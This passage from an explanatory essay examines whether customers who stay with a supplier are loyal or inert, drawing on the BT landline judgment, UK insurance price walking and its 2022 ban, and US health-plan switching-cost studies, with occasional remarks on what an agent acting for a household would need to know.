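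Le Patourel's argument that consumers generally stay put through inertia also failed to explain why about two-thirds of these consumers had left within seven years. Neither a general tendency to inertia nor the departures could establish whether BT's remaining customers were engaged. Given these limits, the tribunal wrote that it could not "possibly identify the individual motivation of each and every customer", and claimed only that a substantial number attached "a degree of positive value" to the brand.

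### The customers who never left

The argument from eventual switching does not apply to people who never switched. These were mainly voice-only customers, and the people who left are a poor guide to them. Someone who decides to get broadband has an occasion to reconsider the telephone contract, but an 80-year-old who doesn't want the internet may never have such an occasion. Almost 60% of voice-only customers were over 75, according to research Ofcom cited.

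Bundles were also of little use to voice-only customers, who did not want broadband. Their realistic alternative was a landline from another company, but all the major suppliers had been raising their line rental. Ofcom thought there were fewer suppliers to choose from because it was so hard to win customers from BT. Some voice-only customers may have looked around, correctly decided that they had little to gain by switching, and actively chosen to stay for that reason, not because of the brand.

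Others may have been worried about switching itself. Around 30% of standalone landline customers had no mobile phone, so if a new supplier had botched the transfer, they might have had no way to ring for help. It would be reasonable to pay a few pounds a month to avoid that risk. An observer could mistake this caution for loyalty, because cautious and loyal customers both keep paying BT. But a guarantee that the line would keep working throughout the switch might persuade the cautious customers to leave, while the loyal ones would still have a reason to stay.

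An experiment could have shown how many of these customers would stay once they knew what else was on offer. In 2017 Ofcom proposed that BT work with it to test ways to tell standalone customers about better deals. If BT had written to randomly chosen voice-only customers with the name and price of a cheaper landline, the result would have shown the minimum number of customers kept in place by friction, as Ofgem's letters did for energy. Comparing existing customers with new ones, as economists have done for health plans, would have been harder because hardly anyone was taking up a landline on its own for the first time.

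### The willingness-to-pay fallacy

Le Patourel asked for permission to appeal, partly on the ground that the tribunal had committed the *willingness-to-pay fallacy*, the mistake of assuming that a dominant company's price must be fair because customers pay it. In an earlier case about phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, the Court of Appeal had explained that if willingness to pay determined value, value would mean "anything that an exploitative and abusive dominant undertaking could get away with". A patient who depends on a drug will pay a great deal for it because they need it, whether or not the price is fair.

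Le Patourel argued that the tribunal had treated this as a fallacy only where customers are completely captive, although a dominant company can also exploit customers who have alternatives. Le Patourel also argued that the tribunal had contradicted itself. In defining the market, it had described the people who did not move to bundles as those most willing to pay or least able to switch, but in assessing fairness, it took their staying as evidence that they valued the brand.

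The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal on 1 August 2025. Lord Justice Green, with whom Lord Justice Newey agreed, held that whether a payment reflects compulsion or choice is a question of fact and degree. The customers of a monopoly that supplies something essential must pay or go without. If a dominant company has only 45% of its market, many of its customers may be choosing it. BT's position was less clear, since it had a very high market share but was losing customers quickly. In Green's view, the tribunal had found on the evidence that customers were free to leave and that part of what they paid above the benchmark reflected something they appreciated; it had not simply assumed that payment proved value.

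That answers the accusation of a legal error. But freedom to leave shows only that customers weren't forced to pay. If a customer could have left on any day but never thought of it, their payments don't show that they valued the service at its price. The tribunal knew this, so it also asked about inertia. Its conclusion about value therefore depends heavily on its finding that the customers were not generally inert, which it based mainly on the fact that most of them later switched.

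The Court of Appeal could not re-examine that finding because it hears appeals of this kind only on points of law. Green also stressed that judges who had not heard the evidence should be slow to interfere with the tribunal's assessment of it. The refusal therefore leaves the finding in place but does not independently confirm that BT's customers stayed out of loyalty.

Green did wish that the tribunal had explained how the various items of value added up to the whole excess. The judgment gives an admittedly crude example: if the excess is £6 a month and four features have value, would customers have paid £1.50 for each? Nobody had measured that. Someone deciding whether to move a particular customer would need at least a rough answer, because the customer may like BT but not enough to pay an extra £72 a year for it.

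### A fair price and a customer's wishes

The tribunal had to decide whether BT had treated 3.7 million people unfairly, and for that it was enough that a substantial number of them valued the brand. The finding does not show which ones did. Other parts of the tribunal's reasoning, such as the range of profit margins among companies that sold bundles, did not concern what customers wanted.

Courts must also reach a decision when the evidence is poor. Le Patourel had to prove the claim, although BT had to produce evidence to justify charging more than the benchmark, and the tribunal could not delay its decision for years to run an experiment. A relative who looks after one customer's bills doesn't have to decide on poor evidence and can ask the customer.

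A customer might leave a provider whose price is legally fair as soon as they heard of a cheaper line, or stay with one that overcharged them even if they knew every alternative. If Le Patourel had won, BT would have owed damages even to customers who loved it, and they would have had no more reason to leave than before.

The £7 cut of 2018 meant that voice-only customers paid less whether they had stayed with BT out of loyalty, out of caution or because they had never looked at other suppliers, and nobody had to leave BT to benefit. Moving them all to a cheaper supplier might have saved them as much, but it would have taken BT away from the people who wanted it.

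## Insurance price rises for loyal customers

BT and the energy suppliers charged broadly the same price to everyone who stayed on a given contract. Home and car insurers quote each customer a separate price every year, and until 2022 many UK insurers charged more to customers they expected to stay. Regulators call this *price walking*, which means raising a customer's price at each renewal because they have stayed.

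In September 2018 the charity Citizens Advice made a super-complaint about loyalty penalties in five markets. A super-complaint comes from an officially designated consumer body, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must answer it within 90 days. The CMA's *Tackling the loyalty penalty* (2018) put the total penalty at about £4 billion a year: £1.1 billion in cash savings, nearly £1 billion in broadband, £0.8 billion in mortgages, £0.7 billion in home insurance and £0.3 billion in mobile phones.

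As in energy, customers could not all have saved this much at once, because companies that had to close the gap would probably have raised prices for new customers. Some of the data were also poor. The savings figures dated from 2013, and estimates of how many mobile customers were overpaying ranged from 1.5 million to 4 million.

The mortgage estimate was more careful, because it compared each borrower's rate with a deal the same lender would have given them. It left out people with little left to repay. Of the other borrowers who had ended up on their lender's default rate, about half would have gained nothing by switching, whether or not they had checked.

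### How insurers predicted who would stay

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how insurers treat their customers, was already studying home and motor insurance. Its *General insurance pricing practices* (2019) explains that a premium covers the insurer's expected claims, its expenses, and a margin. Two customers with the same risk should cost about the same to insure, but only one firm in the FCA's sample applied a uniform margin to all its business.

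The other insurers used statistical models to estimate how likely each customer was to renew at different prices, and updated the models by testing small price changes. They combined this with likely sales of extras, such as legal cover, to estimate what a customer would be worth over several years. If a customer seemed likely to stay, the insurer offered a low first price, sometimes below cost. It then raised the price at each renewal until it had recovered the discount, and often kept raising it after that. Some firms used more than 400 pieces of information to set prices. The information insurers used included where people shopped, which web browser they had, their credit history and whether their policy renewed automatically.

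An insurer only needed to predict how likely a customer was to stay. An agent acting for the customer needs to know why they would stay, which it can't learn from that prediction, however accurate it is.

Automatic renewal made it easier for customers to stay with their insurer. Every insurer in the sample offered it, mostly as an opt-out default, and 59% of home policies and 68% of motor policies renewed this way. It can keep drivers who forget to renew from driving uninsured, which is illegal. But a few insurers took automatic renewal as a sign that a customer would accept a higher price, and at least one charged those customers higher margins as a result.

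Leaving an insurer took more effort than joining one. Most insurers made customers phone to cancel automatic renewal, even if they had bought the policy online. The CMA saw cases where customers waited an hour to reach a cancellation team, and one where the supplier told a customer that a reply would take two days, by which time the policy would have renewed. Insurance customers who tried to leave after renewal sometimes faced administration fees of £50 to £75.

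### Five renewals later

Insurance Journal's *UK Seeks to Reform How Motor, Home Insurers Treat Loyal Customers* (2020) reports the FCA's figures for a typical risk. New customers paid an average of £130 for buildings insurance, while those who had been with their insurer for more than five years paid £238. For motor insurance, the averages were £285 and £370.

Suppose a household buys the buildings policy at £130 and its risk never changes. The insurer raises the price by the same percentage at each of five renewals, until it reaches £238, while new customers still pay £130.

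| Year | Price | Extra compared with a new customer |
|---|---|---|
| First year | £130 | £0 |
| First renewal | £147 | £17 |
| Second renewal | £166 | £36 |
| Third renewal | £187 | £57 |
| Fourth renewal | £211 | £81 |
| Fifth renewal | £238 | £108 |

Each rise is about 13%, and together they cost the household about £300. People in the FCA's survey valued the time and effort of searching and switching at an average of £38 for home insurance. A household that valued it at £38 and looked only a year ahead would do best to stay at the first two renewals and switch at the third, even though its tastes had not changed. If it planned further ahead, it would leave sooner, because switching also lowers the price at the next few renewals.

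The household's original choice is good evidence that it preferred this policy at £130 to whatever else it looked at that day. To prefer the same policy at £238, while similar cover still costs £130, it would have to value its insurer at £108 a year more than the alternatives. Nothing about the purchase suggests that it does. Comparison websites list the cheapest policies first, so if the household took the first result, it was probably choosing on price, and the same preference would now lead it to switch. The original choice is still useful evidence of the household's other preferences, such as how much cover it wanted.

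An agent would repeat the willingness-to-pay fallacy if it inferred from the payment that the household thinks the policy is worth £238. The insurer may even have set that price because it predicted that this customer wouldn't check.

A renewal can be a fresh choice if the customer reads the notice and accepts the new price. Since April 2017 insurers have had to show last year's premium on the notice. According to the CMA, 11% to 18% more home insurance customers switched or negotiated when the FCA tested this. Customers could already look up the old price, so without the reminder at least some of them would probably have renewed without noticing the rise.

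None of the notices the FCA reviewed gave the end of an introductory discount as a reason for a higher price, or told customers they could ask for a lower one. In the FCA's survey, 60% of people who had tried to negotiate said they got a reduction.

A comparison with last year's price can also hide a large increase over many years. The CMA describes a man with dementia whose home insurance rose from £200 to £1,499 over 15 years of automatic renewals, while the company told him he was getting loyalty discounts. He could have bought equivalent cover online for £150. Rises of about 15% a year would produce that increase, so each notice may not have looked alarming on its own. The CMA suggested that notices might also show how much the price had risen since the customer's first premium.

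### Who paid, and whether they knew

The FCA called a margin high if the customer paid at least 50% more than the market average for their risk, and very high if they paid at least double. About six million policyholders paid high or very high margins in 2018, four million in home insurance and two million in motor. They would have saved about £1.2 billion that year by paying the average for their risk.

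Some of the six million had received a discount in earlier years, which figures for a single year don't show. About a quarter of those with home insurance and nearly half of those with motor insurance had been with their insurer for less than four years. Long tenure was a useful warning sign, but an agent that checked only long-standing customers would have missed many people who were overpaying.

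Among people with combined buildings and contents insurance, those with incomes below £30,000 paid higher margins than those with higher incomes. Older people also tended to pay higher margins for home insurance, mostly because they had stayed with their provider longer. The CMA cites a survey in which 43% of people aged 65 or over with home insurance had kept the same provider for at least ten years, compared with 16% of all adults with home insurance.

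About 90% of respondents to the FCA's survey believed that new customers paid less than comparable existing ones. But based on their answers, the FCA classed 55% of home insurance customers as possibly unaware of how good their own deal was. Insurers earned margins on these customers that were 6 percentage points higher than on the rest. The difference in motor insurance was only 1 point. About a third of customers assumed that their premiums rose because insurance had become more expensive to provide.

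The FCA concluded that insurers charged higher prices mainly to people who lacked this awareness. Its figures for home insurance also fit other explanations. Customers who preferred a brand they knew and trusted paid a median margin of 39%, against 28% for those who preferred a lower price, a bigger difference than the one for awareness. People who knew they could do better but didn't think it worth the hassle also paid more than those who thought their deal was among the cheapest. However, the FCA found no link between margins and the switching costs people reported, perhaps because such costs are hard to measure.

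The answers about brands are hard to interpret. Well-known brands may charge everyone more, as the FCA acknowledged. A customer may also be comfortable with a brand because they trust it not to overcharge them, and might stop being comfortable if they saw the price for new customers. As with BT's landline, people can value a brand, but at less than the full amount they are paying for it.

### The case for cheap first years

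Higher prices for long-standing customers partly paid for discounts to new ones, which the CMA calls the *waterbed effect*. Insurers expected to earn more from customers in later years, so they competed hard to win them with low first prices. On an average home premium of £231, insurers made about £8 from the insurance itself, or £25 once extras and investment income were included. The FCA found no evidence of excessive profits. Low introductory prices can encourage people to shop around and help new companies get started.

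If everyone pays low prices in some years and high prices in others, the differences may roughly even out. The CMA pointed out that this depends on most people switching from time to time. If the same people switch every year and the others never do, those who stay always pay for the switchers' discounts. Insurers also spend money winning the same customers back from one another. The FCA put the cost of attracting new business at £2.3 billion a year, which it expected all customers to pay for through higher prices.

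The defence would be more convincing if insurers had offered their biggest discounts to the people least likely to check prices later, because the discounts would then have offset some of what those customers went on to overpay. The FCA looked for this pattern and found little evidence of it. It also found no sign that the system helped people on low incomes to afford insurance.

In the FCA's survey, 87% of home insurance customers thought it unfair for a customer of five years to pay more than a comparable new one, but about 80% thought it fair that people who shop around save money. These views are in tension, because it is hard to reward shopping around without charging more to people who don't do it.

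The defence is about whether the market as a whole is fair. It gives a particular household no reason to keep paying £238 so that strangers can get the same cover for £130.

### The 2022 ban

Since 1 January 2022, insurers may not charge a home or motor customer more at renewal than they would charge an equivalent new customer. Under the FCA's 2020 proposal, the comparison is with a new customer buying through the same sales channel. Insurers can still set the new-customer price as they choose. They must also let customers cancel automatic renewal through every channel they use to sell the policy, so someone who bought online no longer has to phone.

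In July 2025 economists at the FCA published *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025). They used policy records from the start of 2019 to March 2024 for about 10% of the customers of 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers.

Existing home insurance customers paid an average of £95.38 more than new ones before the ban and £49.17 more afterwards. The gap narrowed almost entirely because the average premium for new customers rose from £176.64 to £222.36. The average for existing customers fell only from £272.02 to £271.53, though the fall was larger after inflation. In motor insurance, new customers already paid £20.76 more than existing ones before the ban, and the difference grew to £109.19. The evaluators counted this as a success because new motor customers are riskier on average, and price walking had hidden how much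 less long-standing customers should have been paying.

The pandemic and then the rising cost of repairs also affected prices, so comparing prices before and after the ban can't isolate its effect. The ban applied to all insurers, which left no unaffected insurers for comparison. Chan and colleagues therefore compared policies by how much the ban should have affected them. They grouped policies with the same underwriter, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover. For each group, they estimated how much the margin had risen with every extra year a customer stayed before the ban.

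The ban should have had a large effect where margins had risen steeply and very little effect where they had not risen. Inflation should have affected both kinds of group about equally, so any difference in how their prices changed after the ban estimates its effect. This method, called *continuous difference-in-differences*, assumes that prices in the groups would have followed similar paths without the ban. The evaluators found strong evidence that prices had followed similar paths before it.

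The ban cut motor prices by an estimated average of £6.63 a policy (range £0.68 to £12.59). That would save customers about £1.6 billion over ten years, compared with the £2.5 billion the FCA had predicted. The estimates showed no significant effect on home insurance prices, so the ban may have had no effect there, or one too small for the method to detect. The method would also miss any change that affected every group equally. For example, insurers that had never charged loyal customers more might have raised their new-customer prices because their rivals had.

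Existing home insurance customers still pay more on average, and margins still rise somewhat with tenure. The FCA's supervisors found mostly technical errors and no evidence of deliberate breaches. One possible explanation is that people who choose the cheapest policy are more likely to switch to another cheap one, while people who choose a more expensive policy for other reasons tend to stay. Long-standing customers would then pay more on average even if no insurer penalised anyone for staying, which is an example of what Heckman called heterogeneity.

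Insurers may also have found ways round the rule. The evaluation describes how a company could raise prices for all customers of an established brand and use another brand to attract new customers. It could also sell new customers a cheaper "bronze" policy and leave existing customers on a renamed version of the old policy.

Between 2020 and 2022, newer customers became modestly more likely to leave their insurer and long-standing customers less likely. The overall rate of leaving hardly changed, from 26% to 25% in home insurance and from 39% to 40% in motor. Chan and colleagues think that easier cancellation helped people who wanted to leave, while fairer prices gave long-standing customers less reason to. If so, some long-standing customers had been watching their premiums, because customers who never looked would have stayed at either price. But the records don't include customers' reasons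 for leaving, and the sharp price rises of 2023 led some people to give up their insurance altogether.

The evaluators also suggest that people with automatic renewal have now chosen it more actively because they can cancel it more easily, but this is doubtful. The share of home policies that renewed automatically by default rose from 54% to 70% after the ban, while the share of customers who cancelled the feature rose only from 15% to 17%. Most of those who kept it may never have thought about it.

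### Switching a loyal customer after the ban

In September 2020, *Car and home insurers face ban on charging existing customers more* (Schraer, 2020) told MoneySavingExpert's readers never to auto-renew, because new customers usually got the best prices. An agent could have followed the same rule. If it knew only that a household had renewed its home insurance five times, it would have had good reason to think the household was overpaying.

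Five renewals are now much weaker evidence that a household is overpaying. Under the ban, its insurer should quote it no more than a similar new customer would pay. Another insurer may still be cheaper, so an agent has to compare actual quotes. It should probably expect smaller savings from switching than before, because the average price for new home insurance customers has risen by about a quarter.

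The ban also makes it less costly for an agent to wait. In the earlier example, the extra cost of staying grew from £17 to £108 because the household kept renewing. Under the ban, another renewal should not widen the gap by itself. If the agent isn't sure what the household wants, it can ask, and if it gets no answer, it can ask again next year.

A careless switch can do more harm in insurance than in electricity, which is the same whoever supplies it. According to figures from the comparison website Go.Compare, cited by Chan and colleagues, the number of basic "essentials" car policies, which are cheaper but cover less, almost tripled after the ban began. The compulsory excess in motor insurance, the part of a claim that customers must pay themselves, has also risen. An agent that compared only premiums could save a household £40 but leave it without cover it had deliberately chosen.

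A household's original choice of insurer is also somewhat better evidence of its preferences than it used to be, because the insurer can now charge it no more at renewal than it would charge a new customer. The household may not have compared insurers since, and the market may have changed, but a higher premium is now more likely to reflect the cost of claims and less likely to be a penalty for staying.

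The pricing rule covers only home and motor insurance and extras sold with them. For pet or travel insurance, a long run of automatic renewals may still be a sign that the customer is overpaying.

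## Health plans: separating attachment from inertia

American health insurance sometimes lets researchers compare the choices the same people make with and without an existing plan, a comparison the British regulators never had for suppliers. People with cover through an employer or a public programme usually keep last year's plan if they do nothing, but occasionally an employer replaces its plans and everyone has to choose a new one. Researchers can also use medical records to estimate what each plan would have cost a particular family.

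### An employer that made everyone choose

Handel's *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013) studied a large firm that introduced a new menu of health plans and required all staff to choose one, with no default. According to an earlier version, *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets* (2011), the firm employed about 9,000 people and made the change partway through the period studied, 2004 to 2009. It repeatedly reminded staff by post and email, and only about 0.6% failed to choose. In later years, employees who did nothing kept their plan from the year before.

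Three of the new plans gave access to the same doctors and covered the same treatments. They differed in their premiums and in how much of a medical bill the employee had to pay. Handel names them after their deductibles, the amounts a single member pays before the insurance contributes: $250, $500 and $1,200. Attachment to a doctor therefore gave an employee no reason to prefer one of the three, whereas it did give long-standing Blue Cross members a reason to prefer their plan in the Harvard data that Samuelson and Zeckhauser used.

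After the first year, the firm reset the premiums to reflect what each plan had cost. For a family in the top income band, the annual premium rose by $420 for the $250 plan and fell by $1,560 for the $500 plan. Staff who joined the firm that year chose a plan at the new prices, while those who had joined a year earlier already had one.

| Group | Chose $250 plan | Chose $500 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Joined in the first year, first choice | 21% | 23% |
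| Same people a year later | 20% | 26% |
| Joined in the second year, first choice | 11% | 43% |

Each group had just over 1,000 people, and the groups were almost identical in age, sex, income and medical spending. If their preferences were also similar, nearly half of the earlier joiners who still had the $250 plan would not have chosen it if they had been new.

The new premiums also created an accidental test of whether any preference could explain staying in the same plan. For some combinations of income and family size, the $250 plan now cost more than the $500 plan however healthy or ill the family was. Economists call such an option *dominated*. The firm hadn't noticed this. Of 559 employees whose plan had become dominated, only 61 changed plan that year, and by the following year only a quarter of those still at the firm had done so. Staying cost them an average of at least $374 a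 year, whatever their health.

Fear of illness can't explain this, because the $500 plan was also cheaper in a bad year. Attachment to a doctor can't explain it either. Some employees may have thought avoiding the paperwork was worth more than $374, but that is also a form of friction. Some kind of friction kept almost nine in ten of this group in their plan, so their staying was not evidence that they liked it.

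### How large the hurdle was

To put a dollar figure on inertia for all staff, Handel modelled how a family values a plan. In simplified form, the family ends the year with

*x* = *W* − *P* − *M* + *η* × *S*

where *W* is its wealth, *P* the premium and *M* the medical bills that the plan leaves it to pay. *S* is 1 for the plan the family already has and 0 for any other. The switching cost, *η*, is a sum of money: the family treats keeping its plan as being worth *η* dollars. The full model adds some random variation, a dislike of the savings account attached to the $1,200 plan, and a liking for the $250 plan among families with very high medical costs.

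A family doesn't know *M* when it chooses. Handel used past diagnoses and spending to estimate *f*(*M*), the probability of each possible level of bills. The family's satisfaction with an outcome is *u*(*x*) = −(1/*γ*) × e^(−*γx*), in which a higher *γ* means a stronger dislike of risk. It picks the plan with the highest average satisfaction over all the bills it might face:

*U* = ∫ *f*(*M*) × *u*(*x*) d*M*

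In the year when everyone had to choose, *S* was 0 for every plan, so the switching cost dropped out of the comparison and the choices showed how much risk people were willing to bear. A year later, each family had a default plan, and premiums had changed a great deal. Without a switching cost, families would have chosen again according to the preferences they had just shown. Few did, and the value of *η* that best explains this averages $2,032. The average is about $750 higher for employees who also insured a partner or children than for single employees.

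Handel (2014), in *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets*, describes $2,032 as the amount that employees forgo on average each year. The more careful wording in the working paper is that they forgo *up to* that amount. In the model, a family changes plan only if another is better by more than *η*, and many of those who stayed had much less than that to gain. When Handel simulated cutting *η* by three-quarters while keeping premiums fixed, the average gain was $105 a year. An agent that told its user to expect a saving of $2,032 would usually be overstating it.

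The hurdle also combines several kinds of friction. Handel suspected that inattention was not the main one. Families had roughly three times as much money at stake as single people, but their hurdle was only about 1.4 times as high. If people failed to look regardless of the stakes, the estimated hurdle should have risen in proportion to the money. This argument is weaker if people look more often when they have more to lose, because families would then have been more attentive.

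Handel's dollar figure assumes that families know how their plans work, have a realistic idea of their future medical bills, and look only one year ahead. It also assumes that their tastes do not change between the year of forced choice and the years that follow. When Handel varied some of the other assumptions, such as how dislike of risk differs between people, the average stayed between $1,886 and $2,087. The evidence from dominated plans covers fewer people, but it is more convincing because it relies on almost none of these assumptions.

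### Inattention, hassle and doctors in California

Because the three plans had the same doctors, Handel's results don't show how many people stay in a plan to keep a doctor. *Sources of Inertia in the Individual Health Insurance Market* (Drake, Ryan and Dowd, 2022) examines that question using records from 2014 to 2018 from Covered California, the state's insurance exchange. Households without affordable coverage from an employer or the government can buy private plans there, most of them with a subsidy. Each October, returning households get a letter with the new premium for their current plan. If they do nothing, they stay in that plan, and about 80% stay each year.

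The exchange also records whether a household selected a plan on the website or let the old one renew, which energy suppliers' records did not show. Among returning households, 43% selected a plan, and 55% of those chose the one they already had. Nearly a quarter of returning households therefore explicitly decided to stay, while most of the others who stayed did nothing.

The researchers used a version of the two-step model and two methods to estimate the share of households that look at their options. One method treated an active selection on the website as proof of looking. This is imperfect because some people compare plans and then let the old one renew, while others click on their old plan without considering the rest.

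The other method relies on the October letter. A household that knows every price should respond to the gap between its own premium and the others, whichever of them moves, but a household that hasn't looked knows only the change in its own premium. Drake and colleagues found that people responded more to their own plan's premium than to the others. Even a large *fall* in it made them more likely to look at other plans. A drop of more than $50 a month raised the chance by 38 to 43 percentage points, compared with a drop of less than $10. People who already knew every price wouldn't need a cut in their own premium to prompt them to look. The method has to assume that last year's premium affects this year's choice only by catching the household's attention.

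To separate hassle from attachment to doctors, the researchers used a California rule that requires insurers to sell a plan at each standard level of cover, from bronze to platinum, for every network of doctors they offer. A household can therefore change plans and keep the same network. In the model, a household that looks at its options gives extra value to any plan with its present network, which represents its wish to keep its doctors. It gives a further bonus to its present plan alone, which represents the hassle of changing. Only about 30% of the households that switched stayed within their network, whereas most should have if doctors were the main thing holding people back.

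The two bonuses together came to an estimated $193 or $213 a month, depending on how the researchers measured attention. The hassle bonus made up about 80% of the total and the doctor bonus about 20%. Leaving inattention out of the model raised the total by about three-quarters. Heiss and colleagues had found the same kind of overestimate for Medicare drug plans.

Removing inattention alone would reduce the share of households that keep their plan by about 20 percentage points, and removing hassle alone would reduce it by 14. In the version based on website selections, removing both would cut the share from 79% to 28%, much more than the sum of the separate effects. A household that has looked at the alternatives may still be put off by the forms, and simplifying the forms doesn't help if the household never looks. An agent that compares plans and handles the paperwork could therefore cause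 far more switching than a reminder letter.

The researchers put the loss from inattention and hassle at $1,752 to $1,788 per returning household a year, more than half the median premium. Inattention alone accounted for $1,440 to $1,500. They counted keeping a doctor as a real benefit, but assumed that hassle did the household no real harm. Without that assumption, the total would be somewhat lower, but most of the loss would remain because it comes from inattention.

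A more serious doubt is that the model may overstate how much households' tastes change from year to year. It allows for lasting preferences among the four largest insurers, but redraws the rest of each household's taste for each plan every year. Some of the estimated gain from switching therefore comes from these assumed changes in taste. If tastes are more stable than that, households lose less by staying.

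The figure for doctors is only a fifth of the total, but that is still around $40 a month, or nearly $500 a year, and it is an average. Many doctors belong to several networks, so some of the people who changed network probably kept their doctor. Patients of Kaiser, an insurer with its own doctors, usually could not keep theirs. An agent that relied on the average would underestimate how much a patient halfway through treatment values keeping their specialist. It could instead check whether the specialist accepts the cheaper plan.

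### Tastes that look like switching costs

In *Unobserved Heterogeneity, State Dependence, and Health Plan Choices* (2021, revised July 2025), Pakes, Porter and colleagues argue that models of this kind leave out too much of what people like about particular plans. A patient may value a plan because it includes a certain cardiologist, which the patient's age, income or address would not reveal. If the patient keeps the plan through a price rise, the analyst attributes this to a high switching cost. Heckman described this confusion between heterogeneity and state dependence.

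Their model lets each person have a separate, lasting taste for each plan:

value of a plan = −price − *κ* (if the person would have to switch to it) + *λ* + a random shock

Here *κ* is the switching cost and *λ* is this person's taste for this plan. Nobody can estimate millions of values of *λ* from a few years of records, so the researchers remove them by comparing the same plan's value to the same person in two different years. Because *λ* is the same in both years, it cancels out, leaving a difference that depends on prices, the switching cost and chance.

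Suppose a group of people start in plan A, and in the second year some of them move to plan B at a cost of *κ* each. In the third year, going back to A would cost the movers *κ*, so switching costs have shifted in B's favour by twice *κ*. Suppose B's premium also rises by $300 relative to A's. If *κ* is more than $150, B has become more attractive overall, and the share of movers who stay in B should be at least as large as the share of the original group who moved there. If the share who stay is smaller, *κ* must be below $150. A smaller share is strong evidence of this because the movers probably like B more than the rest of the group did, which ought to make them more likely to stay.

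A different pattern gives a minimum for *κ*. A plan's relative price rises, some members leave, and the price then falls below its original level. If switching were free, at least as many of the original members should be in the plan as before the rise. If fewer are, something is keeping them from coming back. This technique, called *moment inequalities*, produces a range for *κ* instead of a single value.

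The researchers applied it to Commonwealth Care, a subsidised programme in Massachusetts for adults with incomes below three times the poverty line, using choices from 2009 to 2013. Prices in the programme rose and fell sharply. The largest plan, run by Boston Medical Center, raised its average premium from $701 a year in 2011 to $1,171 in 2012, then cut it to $554 in 2013. Of its members who stayed in the programme all three years, 17% left the plan in 2012, and just under a third of those came back in 2013.

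| Method, all using Massachusetts records | Estimated switching cost a year |
|---|---|
| Seven conventional models | $987 to $1,527 |
| Pakes and colleagues' main method | $102 to $186 |
| Their method with a standard assumption about the random shocks | $591 |
| Their method using only comparisons with people's first choices | At least $600 |

Allowing for statistical error, the main range widens to $78 to $450. Even $450 is less than half the lowest conventional estimate. Two of the conventional models included lasting tastes for plans, which they assumed followed a bell curve, and still gave estimates above $1,100. The method should also err on the high side, because it counts any persistence beyond fixed tastes as switching costs.

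The last row of the table compares first choices with later ones, much as Handel and also Drake and colleagues did, and gives a figure above the whole main range. Pakes and colleagues attribute this to low statistical power in those comparisons. They may be right, but the size of the fall clearly depends on which comparisons an analyst trusts.

The method also has trouble distinguishing inattention from attachment among people who never switch. Someone who never opens a letter keeps the same plan whatever happens to its price, and so does someone who would not give up their doctor at any price. A very high *λ* fits both. Because the model assumes that everyone picks the best available option each year and lets the switching cost vary only between broad groups, its estimates will tend to attribute permanent inattention to taste. The low estimate of *κ* is therefore good evidence that people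 who respond to prices face a modest switching cost, but much weaker evidence that people who never move are satisfied.

A simulation in the same paper shows how much *λ* has to explain. The researchers put the low switching cost of $186 into conventional models, which have no *λ* for each person and plan. With the 2012 price rise, those models predicted that Boston Medical Center's share of existing members would fall from 36% to between 3% and 5%, but about five in six of its continuing members stayed. The researchers wanted to show that price predictions depend heavily on the switching cost, and they warn that their own model would not necessarily predict the same shares. But if the switching cost is as low as $186, something else must keep most members in their plans, and their choices alone don't show whether they stay because of their doctors or because they don't open their post.

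A genuine taste for a plan may have begun as inertia. A patient who joined a plan at random and has seen one of its doctors for six years now has a good reason to stay. The model counts this attachment as taste if it already existed during the years it compares. How the attachment began matters little to an agent deciding whether to move the patient.

Results on health suggest that this way of counting affects the estimated switching costs. Pakes and colleagues found costs of $75 to $154 among the sicker members of their lower-income group and $292 to $377 among the healthier ones. *Switching Costs in Medicare Advantage*, a study of private plans for older Americans, instead found higher costs for sicker people. One possible reason is that sick people are more attached to their doctors, which the Massachusetts method treats as taste and other methods may treat as a switching cost. The Medicare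 study also found that people would change plans within the same insurer for an advantage of $233 a month, but would need $944 to change insurers.

Pakes and colleagues' criticism is much weaker against Handel's study, where the plans shared the same doctors and some employees kept a plan that was worse for them in every case. How much we can infer about people's preferences from their staying in a plan depends on what they would give up by switching. Employees at Handel's firm would have given up almost nothing except a lower deductible, while people in Massachusetts might have lost access to their hospital.

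### When many people switch at once

A health insurer's costs, unlike an electricity supplier's, depend heavily on how healthy its customers are. If the insurer can't charge each person according to their health, sick people will tend to choose generous plans, which then become expensive, and healthier people will leave them for cheaper ones. Economists call this *adverse selection*.

Suppose a generous plan has 50 healthy members, who cost it $2,000 a year each, and 50 sick members, who cost it $8,000 each. To break even, it must charge everyone $5,000. If 30 of the healthy members leave for a cheaper plan, the average cost of those who remain is about $6,290, and the plan has to raise its premium by nearly $1,300. The higher premium gives the other healthy members a reason to leave too. Healthy people who stay through inertia slow this process because their premiums in effect subsidise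 everyone else in the plan.

Handel simulated this at the firm, setting each plan's premium at the previous year's average cost per member plus an administrative charge and having employees pay the full difference between plans. With the switching cost cut by three-quarters, 385 people were in the $250 plan six years later, instead of 744. Easier switching had made the average employee $105 a year better off when premiums were fixed, but it left them $115 a year worse off when premiums could respond, a loss equal to 7.7% of what employees paid in premiums.

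These losses fell mainly on people whose choice of plan didn't change, who lost an average of $442 a year because their premiums rose. Those whose choice did change gained an average of $186. Employees with very high medical costs gained slightly. The losers included healthy employees who wanted generous cover but could no longer get it at a reasonable price.

Handel's main calculation leaves out the hassle people avoid when switching becomes easier. Counting all of it as a benefit shrinks the loss from $115 to $13. An agent that does the paperwork saves its user some effort, so the true effect of such agents at this firm would probably be a loss between those two figures.

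Saltzman, Swanson and Polsky (2021), in *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance*, got the opposite result for California's exchange. They estimated an average switching cost of $2,324 a year and simulated removing it. In the simulation, adverse selection got worse, but average premiums fell by 13.2% and people were better off by an average of $902 a year.

Competition explains much of the difference. The employer in Handel's study carried the insurance risk and set premiums to cover costs, so there was no profit margin for more alert customers to drive down. In California, four insurers dominate the market and can charge more when they know their members rarely leave. California also has *risk adjustment*, which transfers money from insurers with healthier members to those with sicker ones. When healthy people leave a generous plan, there is therefore less pressure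 on its premium to rise. Saltzman and colleagues reran the simulation without each of these features.

| Simulated market | Change in average premium without inertia | Gain per head a year |
|---|---|---|
| California as it was | −13.2% | $902 |
| Insurers charge only their average cost | −0.9% | $547 |
| No risk adjustment | −10.9% | $658 |
| Neither market power nor risk adjustment | −2.9% | $250 |

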